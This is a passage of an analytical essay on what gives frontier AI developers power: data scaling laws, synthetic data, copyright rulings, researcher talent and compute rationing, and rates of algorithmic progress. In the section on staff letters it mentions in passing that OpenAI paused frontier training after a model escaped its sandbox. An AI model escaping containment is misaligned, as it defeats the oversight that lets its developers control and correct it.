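Hoffmann and colleagues estimate $\beta$ at about 0.28. Ten times as much data therefore divides the data term by only about 1.9 ($10^{0.28} \approx 1.9$), and a hundred times as much divides it by about 3.6.

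These numbers were slightly wrong. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) recovered 240 of the original results from the colours of a published chart and fitted the formula again. They got a $\beta$ of 0.37, which means that using ten times as much data divides the data term by 2.3. One of the original researchers confirmed that the original team's fitting program had stopped too early.

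The new fit has a higher $\beta$, but it predicts a smaller gain from extra data for Chinchilla, Hoffmann and colleagues' own model, because the data term is smaller to begin with. Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters and trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, or about 20 per parameter. With ten times as much text, its predicted error would fall by about 3.6 per cent under the original numbers and 2.2 per cent under the revised ones. A small drop in error can still mean a noticeable gain in ability, so these percentages don't measure what the data is worth to a developer.

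Both versions assume that all the text is new. Qin, Hamidieh and Alvarez-Melis (2026), in *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining*, extended the formula to cover text that the developer repeats or paraphrases:

$$L = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{(D + \eta D')^{\beta}}$$

$D'$ is the number of reused tokens, and $\eta$ is the value of a reused token relative to a fresh one, from 0 to 1. As a developer reuses its text more, $\eta$ falls and the total benefit approaches a ceiling. The fit also gave a $\beta$ of 0.435, though on models of up to 600 million parameters.

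Larger models can gain less from repeated text, relative to the size of their original collection. At 20 tokens per parameter, their fitted values imply that a 600-million-parameter model could gain as much from endless repetition as from new text four times the size of its original collection. For a 70-billion-parameter model, the equivalent is little more than half the original collection. That model is more than a hundred times larger than any they trained, so the exact figure is unreliable. But if the trend holds, repetition helps least at the frontier, where developers need the most text.

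### When public text runs out

*Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2022) compares the growth of training datasets with the total amount of public text that people have written. It forecasts that datasets will match that total between 2026 and 2032 if trends continue, or slightly earlier if developers overtrain their models, using more text than is efficient for a model of that size.

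The forecast depends less on the size of the stock than one might expect. Bengio and colleagues put the growth of training datasets at about 2.5-fold a year. At that rate, discovering ten times as much usable text would delay exhaustion by

$$\frac{\ln 10}{\ln 2.5} \approx 2.5 \text{ years}$$

Running out of public text would not in itself give any developer power over a rival, because every large developer can download the same text and would reach the limit at about the same dataset size. The advantage would then go to developers that could make new data, buy it, or get access to private collections.

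### Synthetic data, training environments and paid experts

Developers can make new data by having a model rewrite existing text. In *Rewriting Scaling Laws for Synthetic Data with Compute and Data Constraints*, Roberts, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) used a small model to turn web pages into tutorials, tables, lists of questions and answers, or mathematical explanations. They then trained new models on different mixtures of original and rewritten text. The share of rewritten text that worked best rose with training compute, from under 10 per cent at the smallest budget to 32 per cent at $10^{22}$ operations.

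At the largest budget, the new model had 22 billion parameters. It predicted text better than its teacher, the model that had written the rewrites, on 10 of 16 kinds of text. This matters because a model that could never surpass its teacher could not help extend the frontier.

Qin and colleagues had concluded by extrapolation that paraphrasing would be ineffective for models of 7 billion parameters or more. Roberts and colleagues trained a larger model, so their result deserves more weight. The comparison isn't quite fair, however, because Roberts and colleagues had as much fresh text as they wanted. Their rewriting model had also been trained on collections of mathematics and code that the web pages lacked, so some of the gain came indirectly from other people's data.

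They also ran a stricter test with just 5 billion tokens of original text and a rewriting model trained only on those tokens. Training with rewrites still beat the best result from original text alone at every model size they tried, up to 3 billion parameters. Even the largest of all these runs used about a two-thousandth of the estimated compute for GPT-4.

Any developer with enough compute to train a model can also rewrite text for it, because rewriting takes little compute compared with training. Training takes about $6ND$ operations, and rewriting takes about $4N_rRD$, where $N_r$ is the number of parameters in the rewriting model and $R$ is the share of the text that is rewritten. If the rewriting model is as large as the new one and $R$ is 0.32, rewriting adds about 21 per cent to the compute used for training. Roberts and colleagues used a small rewriting model for their 22-billion-parameter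 model, and rewriting added less than 2 per cent.

Developers can also get more out of a fixed dataset with older techniques such as ensembling, which combines the predictions of several models. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) recommends returning to such techniques because available compute is growing much faster than available data. These techniques also favour developers with spare chips.

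Training environments produce a different kind of data. An environment is a task with an automatic check, such as a program with a bug and a set of tests that pass only once the bug is fixed. The model makes many attempts, and reinforcement learning makes the successful kinds of attempt more likely. The developer pays engineers to build the environments and then pays for the compute to run every attempt, which may mean fifty attempts for one success. A start-up can build good environments in a field it knows well, but a large developer can build them in hundreds of fields and run them for longer.

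This works best where a program can check the answer. *Europe and the Geopolitics of AGI* (Negele, Juijn and colleagues, 2025) notes that models excel where clean, machine-readable data is plentiful, as in code and formal mathematics, and often struggle with knowledge that people gain through experience.

Developers can pay experts to supply some of that knowledge by writing problems, model answers and marking schemes. If each example takes a specialist two hours at $100 an hour, a set of 100,000 would cost $20 million. That is 4 per cent of the $500 million computing cost of a current frontier run, but it might be a start-up's entire budget. A large developer can therefore buy a better dataset, but it can't stop rivals from hiring other specialists or even the same ones.

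### Copyright and the price of text

Public text is easy to copy, but its owners may have a legal right to stop developers from training on it. In the United States this depends on fair use, a rule that allows some copying of protected works without permission. Courts consider, among other things, whether the copy serves a new purpose and whether it damages the market for the original.

In June 2025 Judge William Alsup ruled that Anthropic's training on books was fair use, but he did not excuse its use of pirated copies. *The first copyright ruling on generative AI training* (Lee, 2025) reports that Anthropic had downloaded at least seven million of these copies from two pirate libraries in 2021 and 2022. *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training* (The Rio Times, 2026) reports that Anthropic settled the piracy claims for $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 a work, and that the court gave final approval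 in July 2026. Those figures imply that the deal covered about 500,000 works. The settlement protects Anthropic only for what it did before late August 2025 and does not cover what its models produce.

Two days after Alsup's ruling, another California judge, Vince Chhabria, sided with Meta against thirteen authors on the narrower ground that they had offered no meaningful evidence that Meta's models would flood the market for their books. He warned that such copying would often be illegal and that companies would generally have to pay. Mondaq's *Out Of The Shadow Library* (2026) cautions that neither decision broadly protects developers that obtain data unlawfully.

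A federal appeals court was stricter in September 2026, in what seems to be the first appellate decision on AI training and fair use. ROSS Intelligence, a start-up that no longer operates, wanted to compete with Westlaw, Thomson Reuters' legal research service. Thomson Reuters refused to license its content, according to Legal 500's *AI Training And Fair Use After The First Appellate Ruling* (2026), so ROSS trained its search tool on memos that drew on thousands of headnotes, Westlaw's short summaries of points of law. The court held that this was not fair use.

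Thomson Reuters's case against ROSS is about as clear an example as there is of a data owner legally shutting out a rival. National Law Review's *First Federal Appellate Fair Use Ruling on AI Training* explains that the judges' opinions summarised in the headnotes were free to use, and that the court objected that ROSS had copied the headnotes because doing so was easier. But Thomson Reuters could withhold only its summaries, so a richer competitor could have paid lawyers to write new ones.

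The ruling does not settle the question for chatbots, because the court distinguished ROSS's tool from models that generate new text. OpenAI asked a New York court in September 2026 to declare that training on news articles is fair use, and The Rio Times had found no decision by early November.

Much depends on whether courts count lost licence fees as damage to an owner's market. The appeals court counted them, but the two California judges did not. Baker Botts' *Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) explains that Chhabria found the argument circular, because an owner loses a fee only if the law already requires the developer to pay one. If more courts follow the appeals court, licences that rich developers sign voluntarily could be used as evidence that a market exists, which would make it harder for poorer developers to train without paying.

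Anthropic's settlement cost three times as much as the computing for a frontier training run, but less than 2 per cent of what the company raised at its stock-market listing. A small developer with the same liability would have gone bankrupt. However, the liability came from pirating books, and Alsup's ruling allows developers to buy printed books and scan them instead. Half a million second-hand books at $10 each would cost $5 million before scanning, which many start-ups could afford.

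A rule that developers need the owner's permission to train on a text would favour rich developers much more. An owner could refuse a small customer, sell exclusive rights to a large one, or charge everyone the same fixed fee. A royalty tied to revenue would be easier on newcomers. Mercatus Center's *Is Data Really a Barrier to Entry?* argues that data is not currently a barrier in generative AI because developers can already get training data from open sources or buy it. This is reasonable for general text while training on it remains fair use. It fits specialised collections less well, since their owners can refuse to sell, as Thomson Reuters did.

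### China's large population

The number of people who use a company's product matters more for gathering data than the population of its home country. This weakens the common argument that China will have an advantage in AI because its 1.4 billion residents generate so much data. ChatGPT had around 800 million weekly users by late 2025, according to the Government Office for Science, and American companies can collect data from customers in most of the world. China's users are also divided among several competing developers.

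Diminishing returns weaken the argument further. China has about four times as many people as the United States, but in the formula that Allcott and colleagues fitted to Bing's logs, four times as many searches would raise the click rate by only a little over one percentage point. Chatbots may learn more from their users than search engines do, but Chinese developers have not treated data as their strength or their main problem. Liang Wenfeng of DeepSeek said the problem was the chip embargo.

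A large population helps with products that depend on local records, such as face recognition trained on footage from a country's street cameras. It helps much less with general-purpose models, which learn from text that developers everywhere can download. The law can also cancel out the advantage of a large population. The European Union has more people than the United States, yet Negele and colleagues find that data regulation, along with a shortage of compute, constrains European AI companies.

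### Hospital and government records

Hospitals and governments are more likely to hold the next scarce datasets. Their records are private, took decades to accumulate and cannot be reconstructed from a model's answers. A hospital's power over developers depends on how many others hold similar records. A developer that one hospital refuses can approach another, but it would struggle to replace a national health service's pooled records of a whole population.

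The records may also lack what a developer needs. Hagiu and Wright give the example of x.ai, a company that made an automated assistant for arranging meetings. x.ai's founder pointed out that none of Google's huge numbers of emails and calendar entries recorded how people negotiate with an AI agent. A medical record lists tests, diagnoses and treatments, but may omit the doctor's reasons for choosing them. The hospital would then have to pay its doctors to add those reasons, and a developer could hire doctors to write such explanations without the hospital.

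Negele and colleagues report that by 2025 general-purpose models outperformed doctors on certain diagnostic tests, presumably without much access to private hospital records. Those records are probably more useful for predicting how real patients will fare over many years, which a written test cannot measure. A health service could therefore decide which company builds the best system for that purpose. Even if a government forbade every hospital in the country to deal with a particular developer, however, that developer could still train a frontier model on other data.

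## Talent and the leverage of researchers

People who know how to train a frontier model have some power over their employers, because chips and data are useless to a developer without them. Any Anthropic researcher can resign at short notice, for example, while the company has contracts for computing power that run until 2045. How much power these people have depends on how hard they are to replace and whether they could do the same work elsewhere.

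### What researchers know that they do not publish

Researchers usually publish the methods that worked and leave out most of the failed attempts, the settings they changed halfway through, and the small experiments whose results did not hold for larger models. Much of what they learn from these is tacit knowledge, which people can use but struggle to put into words.

In the early 1970s the sociologist Harry Collins studied British laboratories that were trying to copy a new kind of laser. He found none that had succeeded using only published articles. The successful laboratories had all been in contact with people who already had a working laser.

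Meta's published logbook for OPT-175B, a language model it trained in 2021 and 2022, shows the same problem in AI in unusual detail. Over two months, hardware failures forced the team to restart the run by hand at least 35 times. The model's error also sometimes shot up instead of falling, so the engineers went back to an earlier saved copy, lowered the learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the weights) and tried again. Anyone can read what they did, but engineers learn when to step in mostly through practice.

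Few people get to train frontier models, where the computing for one training run costs about $500 million. A team without experience of several runs could waste months of expensive computing on problems that an experienced researcher would expect. The companies with the largest clusters therefore largely decide how many people gain this experience.

An employer has few ways to keep that knowledge when a researcher leaves. Trade-secret law lets a company sue someone who takes its code or documents, but people can still use their general skill in a new job. California, where OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta have their headquarters, refuses to enforce most contracts that forbid employees to join a competitor. English law is more favorable to employers, and Google DeepMind has reportedly barred some of its British staff from working for rivals for up to a year, while continuing to pay them.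 In California, companies rely mainly on high pay and on shares that staff receive only if they stay for several years.

Losing a researcher also differs from losing a chip because the researcher's former colleagues still know many of the same things. But a company cannot own the talent it hires, and its methods become a little less exclusive each time a researcher takes that knowledge to a new employer.

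### The CSET survey of AI researchers

CSET, a research centre at Georgetown, surveyed AI researchers in 2022 about what their work depended on. It reported on the survey in *The Main Resource Is the Human* (2023), and *Resource Democratization* (Gelles, Kinoshita and colleagues, 2024) analysed the same survey in more detail.

The team compiled about 31,000 email addresses of people who had published in leading AI journals or conferences while at a US institution, or who had technical AI jobs in industry. It received 410 complete responses and 123 partial ones. If it emailed everyone on the list, fewer than 2 per cent answered. Of those who completed the survey, 67 per cent worked in universities and 29 per cent in companies.

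Each respondent picked the project from the previous five years that had contributed most to their field, and rated how important several factors had been to its success. Ninety per cent rated specialised knowledge, talent or skills "very" or "extremely" important, compared with 52 per cent for large amounts of compute and 51 per cent for unique data.

These ratings are weaker evidence than they look, because respondents judged each factor separately and could call all of them important, and few researchers would describe their own skill as unimportant. When asked to choose what they would spend on first if the budget of their current or most recent project doubled, 52 per cent chose hiring researchers, programmers or engineers, and about a fifth chose compute. These answers also depend on the size of the budget, since doubling a small university grant might pay for another researcher but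 not for a large cluster.

The researchers in CSET's survey also had a stake in the answer. 59 per cent strongly agreed that more compute had driven progress over the past decade, and 31 per cent that better algorithms had. For the next decade, 40 per cent strongly agreed that compute would drive progress and 53 per cent that algorithms would. Gilbert + Tobin, an Australian law firm, quotes CSET's warning that researchers tend to find progress from brute force less interesting than progress that needs their creativity.

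The bigger limitation is that the survey covered AI research in general and took place mainly in June and July 2022, before ChatGPT was released. Respondents who used the most compute were significantly more worried about getting enough. Gelles and colleagues accept that compute was holding back progress on the most general models, though they thought this affected only a small minority of researchers. Musser (2023), who led the CSET report, called such language models "important but anomalous".

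Whoever controls advanced AI will control those anomalous models, so the 90 per cent figure is a poor guide to the frontier. It also measures how necessary skill is, rather than how scarce it is. Skill could be extremely important to a frontier developer's latest model even if the developer found it easier to hire another hundred engineers than to get another hundred thousand chips.

### Can Meta buy its way to the frontier?

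Meta is a better test, because in 2025 it had plenty of money and chips but no leading model. It released two Llama 4 models that April to a poor reception. Meta advertised a high place in a popular ranking based on users' votes, but it earned that place with an experimental version different from the one it released. It also postponed the largest model in the family.

In June 2025 Meta agreed to pay about $14.3 billion for 49 per cent of Scale AI, a company that prepares training data. Scale's chief executive, Alexandr Wang, moved to Meta to run its new Superintelligence Labs. Meta then recruited researchers from OpenAI, Google and other competitors, reportedly offering a few more than $100 million each. The Scale deal alone cost as much as the computing for 28 frontier training runs, although Meta also got a large share of a working business.

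Meta's new lab released its first model, Muse Spark, in April 2026, but many people remained unconvinced. Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026) described Meta's AI work as plagued by dysfunction and leadership changes, and said there was no obvious reason to expect a cutting-edge general model from the company.

Meta's results soon improved. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, combines its results into a single index. Its *Four frontier launches in eight days* (2026) gives July scores of 51 for Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 and 59 for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. By September, Muse Spark 1.3 scored 48 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 47, so Meta had gone from eight points behind the same OpenAI model to one point ahead. Artificial Analysis had changed the tests by then, so the July and September scores aren't directly comparable, and the change may account for some of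 Meta's gain.

The leading developers had also improved their models. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra both scored 53 in September. Artificial Analysis (2026) ranked Meta third among developers, ahead of Google. Meta was further behind in software work, where Muse Spark 1.3 scored 54 on Artificial Analysis' coding agent index and the two leading models scored 62.

Meta has since released three more models. Meta's *Muse Wonder* (2026) claims state-of-the-art results on several tests of AI agents for the two larger ones, Muse Wonder and Muse Wonder Full. Meta's *Introducing Our Smallest, Most Efficient Model* (2026) claims that the smallest, Muse Ember, matches the best score of Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5 at about a third of the cost, using estimated costs for Muse Ember.

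Meta went from an embarrassing release to third place in about 17 months. The new staff probably helped, since Meta already had chips and money when Llama 4 disappointed. But Meta also rebuilt its training software from scratch and opened Prometheus, a gigawatt-scale data centre, where it trained Muse Wonder. Meta attributes the new model's better performance on unfamiliar tasks to larger and stronger base models, which need more compute as well as skill.

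Other developers caught up in the same period. Only two had a model above 50 on the index in early June 2026, but six did by mid-July. One of the six was Moonshot AI, a Chinese company whose Kimi K3 scored 57, six points more than Muse Spark 1.1. Moonshot was much poorer than Meta and had not spent anything like $14 billion on recruiting a chief AI officer, yet it had a higher-scoring model by the same month. Some of Meta's progress may therefore have come from methods that were spreading through the whole industry.

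SpaceX's AI business, SpaceXAI, may have had chips without enough talent to use them. It built two enormous data centres in record time, but key staff kept leaving. Second Thoughts concludes that the company rented one of the centres to Anthropic because it couldn't make use of it, though the rental income is another good explanation. The conclusion also looks too harsh now, since SpaceXAI was fourth in the September ranking, just behind Meta.

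### Noam Shazeer and the pull of compute

Noam Shazeer joined Google in 2000 and co-wrote the 2017 transformer paper with seven others. He left in 2021, after Google decided not to release a chatbot he had developed, and co-founded Character.AI. Hindustan Times' *Google spent $2.7 billion to rehire AI legend Noam Shazeer* describes how Google rehired him in 2024 through a licensing deal with the start-up. The $2.7 billion paid for a licence to Character.AI's technology, and the deal also brought several of Shazeer's colleagues to Google, but the Wall Street Journal reported at the time that his return was a key motive.

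Google made Shazeer co-lead of its Gemini models with Jeff Dean and Oriol Vinyals, according to The Decoder's *Google's Gemini co-lead Noam Shazeer joins OpenAI after two-year return stint*. Less than two years later, he told one of his teams that Google had cut the team's computing power in favour of another project. He left shortly afterwards, in June 2026, to lead OpenAI's research on model architecture, according to Hindustan Times' *Star Google researcher joins OpenAI in coup for ChatGPT creator*.

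Shazeer did not publicly give the cut as his reason for leaving. He called the decision difficult and said he looked forward to working with OpenAI's team. But the timing suggests the cut may have contributed, and Google had also lost him in 2021 after overruling him about a product. Dean has also left and co-founded a new lab, Discovery Loop, so two of Gemini's three leaders are gone.

Other former Google researchers have been more explicit about the role of compute in their departures. In a Bloomberg article, which the Los Angeles Times ran as *Inside the AI compute crunch driving Google researchers to quit* (2026), Andrew Dai said he had found that Gemini could not tell from photographs who was winning a board game. He wanted to work on the problem, but concluded that he would never get enough compute for it at Google and left to found a start-up, Elorian. Ioannis Antonoglou, who had worked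 on the Go-playing program AlphaGo, thought Google was giving too little compute to post-training. He left in 2024 and co-founded ReflectionAI.

These accounts come from people who left and now have start-ups to promote. Researchers who stayed because they had all the chips they wanted would be less likely to appear in such an article. But Google's behaviour supports the founders' story. When Anna Goldie was about to leave DeepMind, the company offered her more computing power to stay.

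Goldie left anyway. Her company, Ricursive Intelligence, raised $335 million and obtained about as much compute as Google had offered her. She gained the right to decide how to use it without asking "like 10 layers above me for permission". Researchers therefore seem to choose where to work based on their control over compute as well as the amount. The option to leave and still get comparable compute has probably become rarer during the 2026 shortage.

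Compute also gives employers power over the researchers who stay. Google Brain, which Google merged with DeepMind in 2023, used to give each researcher credits to spend on chips in an internal market. Colleagues pooled their credits or used those of people on holiday. Google still has a pool of chips for individual projects, but it shrinks when the company trains a large model. Dai recalled that one such run in 2024 stopped some projects for about three months, and that some people abandoned their work. Researchers who want chips now often choose short-term questions that could improve the next Gemini. Tom McGrath, who left Google in 2023, said that researchers in a leading lab who do other work risk having no chips at all.

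A famous researcher can respond to that threat by resigning, but most researchers can't raise $335 million. Their realistic alternative is to join another large company that rations its chips in much the same way.

### Where researchers train and work

MacroPolo's *The Global AI Talent Tracker 2.0* follows the careers of researchers who publish at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. Of those with papers at the 2022 conference, 47 per cent had earned their first degree in China and 18 per cent in the United States. But only 28 per cent worked in China, compared with 42 per cent in the United States. China was catching up quickly, as only 11 per cent had worked there in 2019, compared with 59 per cent in the United States.

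Of the researchers working in the United States, 38 per cent had taken their first degree in China. Together, these figures imply that about a third of the Chinese graduates had gone to work in America:

$$\frac{0.42 \times 0.38}{0.47} \approx 0.34$$

The National Security Policy Center (2026) gives a far higher figure, 72 per cent of Chinese-educated AI researchers, citing an unnamed tracker. It may count a narrower group, such as people who went on to graduate study in America. The lower figure seems more reliable for the wider field, but it is four years old. Conference papers are also an imperfect measure of frontier talent, because leading companies keep much of their best work private.

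China depends less than it once did on AI researchers returning from abroad. More than half of the researchers behind DeepSeek's models had never studied or worked outside China, according to a 2025 study from the Hoover Institution at Stanford.

Companies based elsewhere may direct researchers who live in Europe. DeepMind is in London, but Google owns it and allocates its chips. Researchers can leave foreign-owned labs without leaving Europe, as the three founders of Mistral, the best-known French developer, did. One came from DeepMind and the other two from Meta.

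American immigration rules have become stricter. In September 2025 President Trump imposed a $100,000 fee on new petitions for H-1B visas, the main visa for skilled workers, for workers outside the country. A frontier developer that pays researchers millions of dollars can afford the fee, but a university or small start-up may not be able to. The rule therefore probably strengthens the largest companies' position within the United States, even if it reduces the total number of researchers who come. In October 2025 China opened a new visa for young scientists and engineers.

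US export controls leave Chinese developers with fewer chips, but US visa restrictions may leave them with more researchers, because a Chinese researcher who is refused a visa may work for a Chinese developer instead. Governments that want to keep talented researchers from working for a rival usually do better by admitting them.

### Staff letters and resignations

OpenAI's employees showed in November 2023 how much power staff can have when they act together. The non-profit board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, on 17 November, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. More than 700 of about 770 employees then signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft unless the directors reinstated him and resigned. Altman returned within five days, and most of the directors who had removed him left the board.

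The threat was credible partly because Microsoft had promised jobs to everyone who wanted to come. Microsoft also had the chips and a licence to OpenAI's technology, so the staff could have continued much the same work there. Without the offer, hundreds of researchers would have had to find both employers and computing power. The staff's leverage over the board therefore depended on a company that owned compute.

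The staff also had money at stake. OpenAI was arranging a sale of employees' shares that valued the company at about $86 billion, and the company's collapse would have made those shares nearly worthless. The letter changed who governed OpenAI, but it weakened a check on the chief executive, because the staff overruled a board that existed to put the non-profit's mission ahead of profit. Researchers may want their company to go faster, so they won't necessarily restrain it.

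Any effect of the "Pacing the Frontier" letter of July 2026 is much harder to identify. OpenAI paused frontier training the following month, but Heath links that pause to the model that escaped its sandbox. The letter could have contributed, since managers may find a pause easier to order when many of their researchers want one, but the timing alone doesn't establish that it did.

Staff can also use their leverage to influence smaller decisions. According to Second Thoughts, several engineers at Google DeepMind reportedly threatened to leave if the company made them switch from Claude to Google's own coding tools. Such a threat works only while the engineers are hard to replace, and it would weaken if AI systems could do more of their work.

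Researchers who object to a company's direction can resign and explain why, but employers can make that expensive. Until May 2024, OpenAI's exit agreements said departing staff could lose shares they had already earned if they criticised the company. OpenAI dropped the terms after they became public, and Altman said it had never taken back anyone's shares.

Resigning also removes a critic from the company, so a series of resignations on principle can leave its managers with less internal opposition. Departures have changed the industry most when researchers left together and started a competitor, as Dario Amodei and several colleagues did when they left OpenAI and founded Anthropic in 2021. They could then set their own company's objectives, but they needed chips and billions of dollars from Amazon and Google to keep it at the frontier.

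## Algorithms and how quickly they spread

A developer short of chips can make up part of the gap with better methods, whether it invents or copies them. If inventors could keep their methods secret for years, algorithms would give them power over rivals much as chips do. But if rivals get the same methods within months, everyone's models improve and the developer with the most chips stays ahead.

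### Effective compute

Researchers combine algorithmic efficiency, or how little compute a method needs for a given result, with the amount of hardware in one quantity:

$$\text{effective compute} = \text{physical compute} \times \text{algorithmic efficiency}$$

If a new training method gets last year's result with a third of the compute, a developer with the same chips has three times as much effective compute. In practice, physical compute and algorithmic efficiency grow at the same time. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) puts the growth of physical compute in frontier training runs at about 4.5-fold a year, and estimates that effective compute for pre-training grows more than tenfold a year once efficiency gains are included.

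The word "algorithmic" is slightly misleading, because the measure counts anything that reduces the compute needed, including better data. Epoch AI's newsletter essay *The least understood driver of AI progress* compares GPT-2 with DeepSeek-V3, released almost six years later. If efficiency had improved tenfold a year, the newer model would be about a million times more efficient, yet the two designs are fairly similar. The essay suggests that cleaner training data and more synthetic data explain a good part of the difference in efficiency. This matters for control because developers who publish a model's design often keep its training data to themselves.

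### Why estimates of yearly progress differ

The most commonly quoted estimate of algorithmic progress is about threefold a year. It comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), in which Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues analysed more than 200 test results from 2012 to 2023. They found that the compute needed for a given result halved about every eight months, which is a factor of $2^{12/8} \approx 2.8$ a year. The 95 per cent range of 5 to 14 months corresponds to 5.3-fold to 1.8-fold a year. They looked only at pre-training, and found that growth in compute had contributed more to progress than better algorithms had.

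One of the researchers behind that estimate later acknowledged a serious objection to it in the Epoch AI essay. The estimate assumed that all developers had equally good methods at any given time. In fact, their methods differ, and if the developers with the most compute also tend to have the best methods, it is hard to separate the effects of compute and methods. The economist Parker Whitfill argued that the true growth rate might be up to nine times slower.

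The sixfold estimate is from Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. They used 38 tests to place 179 models on a single scale of capability, and then related each model's capability $C$ to its training compute $F$:

$$C = k \ln F + b$$

Here $k$ is how much extra compute helps, and $b$ is the quality of the methods. The estimate of $k$ comes from three families of Meta's Llama models, because models in a family use the same methods and differ mainly in size. The average was 0.168. Among frontier models, $b$ rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for a fixed capability fell by a factor of $e^{0.297/0.168} \approx 6$ each year. But the three families contain only twelve models, and the result depends heavily on the family used. The full range of estimates runs from no improvement to 50-fold a year.

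MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) measures how quickly the least compute needed to reach each of a series of scores on Artificial Analysis's index fell between 2023 and 2025. MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is an American group that studies the dangers of advanced AI. Across the scores, the median fall was 16-fold a year and a weighted average was about 60-fold. The author's overall guess was 20-fold, with a range of 2 to 200.

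Alibaba's Qwen3-30B-A3B came out about seven and a half months after the company's Qwen2.5-72B, beat it on most tests, and took about a tenth of the compute to train. At that rate, the compute needed to reach a given level of performance would fall roughly 40-fold a year.

Catching up is easier than leading because the follower knows the result is possible and can often train on the leader's outputs. Ho, Denain and colleagues tried to exclude models trained this way, known as distilled models, while MIRI's analysis included them. Many recent models also do more reasoning before they answer, so some of the apparent saving in training compute is offset by the extra compute used for each answer.

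The catch-up method is also unstable, giving a rate of twofold a year at one score and almost 30,000-fold at another. A commenter on *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress* suspected that the high figures came from two unusually wasteful models, Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3. The author removed both and still got a median of 16-fold and an average of 44-fold. The commenter accepted this but maintained that newer models look better partly because developers tune them to the tests.

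These estimates conflict less than they seem to because they measure different things. Threefold is a rate for pre-training up to 2023, sixfold includes some post-training, and 16- to 60-fold is the rate at which developers match a result that somebody has already achieved. The Epoch AI essay gives a guess of tenfold for all kinds of training, with a range of 2 to 50. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists three sources that agree on three- to fourfold, but their agreement is weak evidence because one is the 2024 study, another is a guess by Anthropic's chief executive, and the third concerns the price of running models.

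### How far behind a tenth of the compute leaves a developer

For a developer with a tenth of the leader's compute ($k = 10$) and methods that improve threefold a year ($g = 3$), the earlier formula for chip controls, $t = \ln k / \ln g$, gives a catch-up time of

$$\frac{\ln 10}{\ln 3} \approx 2.1 \text{ years}$$

and for sixfold progress it is $\ln 10 / \ln 6 \approx 1.3$ years. If the follower can also add chips, it gets there sooner. The last column below assumes that its compute grows fivefold a year, the rate Bengio and colleagues give for the largest training runs.

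| Yearly gain in efficiency | Time to reach the leader's present level, compute fixed | The same, compute growing fivefold a year |
|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 25 months | 10 months |
| 6-fold | 15 months | 8 months |
| 16-fold (catching up) | 10 months | 6 months |
| 60-fold (catching up) | 7 months | 5 months |

The leader does not wait, of course. If both developers add compute at the same rate and share all their methods, the follower stays ten months behind for ever at threefold progress. If a ban on chips freezes the follower's compute while the leader's keeps growing, the delay gets longer by

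$$1 - \frac{\ln 3}{\ln 15} \approx 0.6$$

years for every year that passes. The follower starts ten months behind and is 25 months behind by the time it reaches the leader's old level. The catch-up rates in the last two rows can't carry it past the leader either, because they depend on the leader having already built something to copy.

The calculation also assumes that the follower gets every improvement immediately and that an improvement helps a small training run as much as a large one. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, found evidence against the second assumption. When they replaced the components of a small modern transformer with older versions, one at a time, most of the changes less than doubled the compute it needed.

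The transformer's advantage over the LSTM, the design that most language models used before 2017, grew with scale. The Epoch AI essay uses results from Gundlach and colleagues to put the saving in compute at 6.3-fold at $10^{15}$ operations and 26-fold at thirty times that scale. Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated to the scale of 2023 and got a total gain since 2012 of 3,360-fold. They attribute 88 per cent of it (on a logarithmic scale) to two changes, the transformer and a better balance between model size and the amount of data.

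A developer with a tenth of the compute would then get less than the full benefit of a new method, and the times in the table would be too short. But the largest transformer in these experiments had only 29 million parameters, and the extrapolation covers about five orders of magnitude. It is plausible that large developers gain more from algorithms, but nobody has tested this near frontier scale.

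### Do leading developers have secret methods?

If secret methods kept the leaders ahead, their models should do better than other developers' models trained with the same amount of compute. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, tested this with 809 models that came out between October 2022 and March 2025. They used scores on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam covering many academic subjects, and fitted this equation:

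$$\ln\frac{y_i}{1-y_i} = \beta_0 + \beta_c \log_{10} c_i + \delta_t + \nu_j + \varepsilon_i$$

The left side is the score $y_i$ of model $i$, corrected for guessing and converted to log-odds, so that going from 90 to 95 per cent counts for more than going from 50 to 55. On the right, $c_i$ is training compute and $\delta_t$ is an effect for the model's release period, which captures methods that everyone shares. The term $\nu_j$ is an effect for the model's developer, and the residual $\varepsilon_i$ is whatever is specific to the model.

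Ten times as much compute raised the log-odds by 0.79. Dividing another effect by this number turns it into an equivalent amount of compute. The effect for the last period was 0.69, so shared progress was worth a factor of

$$10^{0.69/0.79} \approx 7.5$$

A developer in early 2023 would have needed 7.5 times as much compute to match a model from late 2024. The midpoints of the two periods are about 20 months apart, so the gain is a little over threefold a year, close to the 2024 estimate. In the regression, however, all of this gain comes before mid-2024, so the yearly rate isn't very reliable.

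Mertens and colleagues used a Shapley decomposition to see how much of the variation in scores each factor explains. Large models tend to be recent and to come from rich companies, so the share of the variation attributed to each factor depends on the order in which the factors are added to the equation. The Shapley method averages the results over every order. Across all 809 models, compute explained 32 per cent of the variation, while developer effects and shared progress together explained about 21 per cent. The other 47 per cent was specific to individual models. Among models from the ten major developers, compute's share rose to 45 per cent.

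Compute mattered much more at the frontier. Mertens and colleagues split the scores of Llama 2 70B, the best model in the first period, and GPT-4.5, the best in the last, into the same components. Compute accounted for 77 per cent of the first score and 88 per cent of the second, which they summarise as 80 to 90 per cent. The log-odds rose by 2.5 between the two models. Extra compute contributed 2.9, shared progress 0.7 and developer effects 0.3, but GPT-4.5's rather inefficient use of compute reduced the total.

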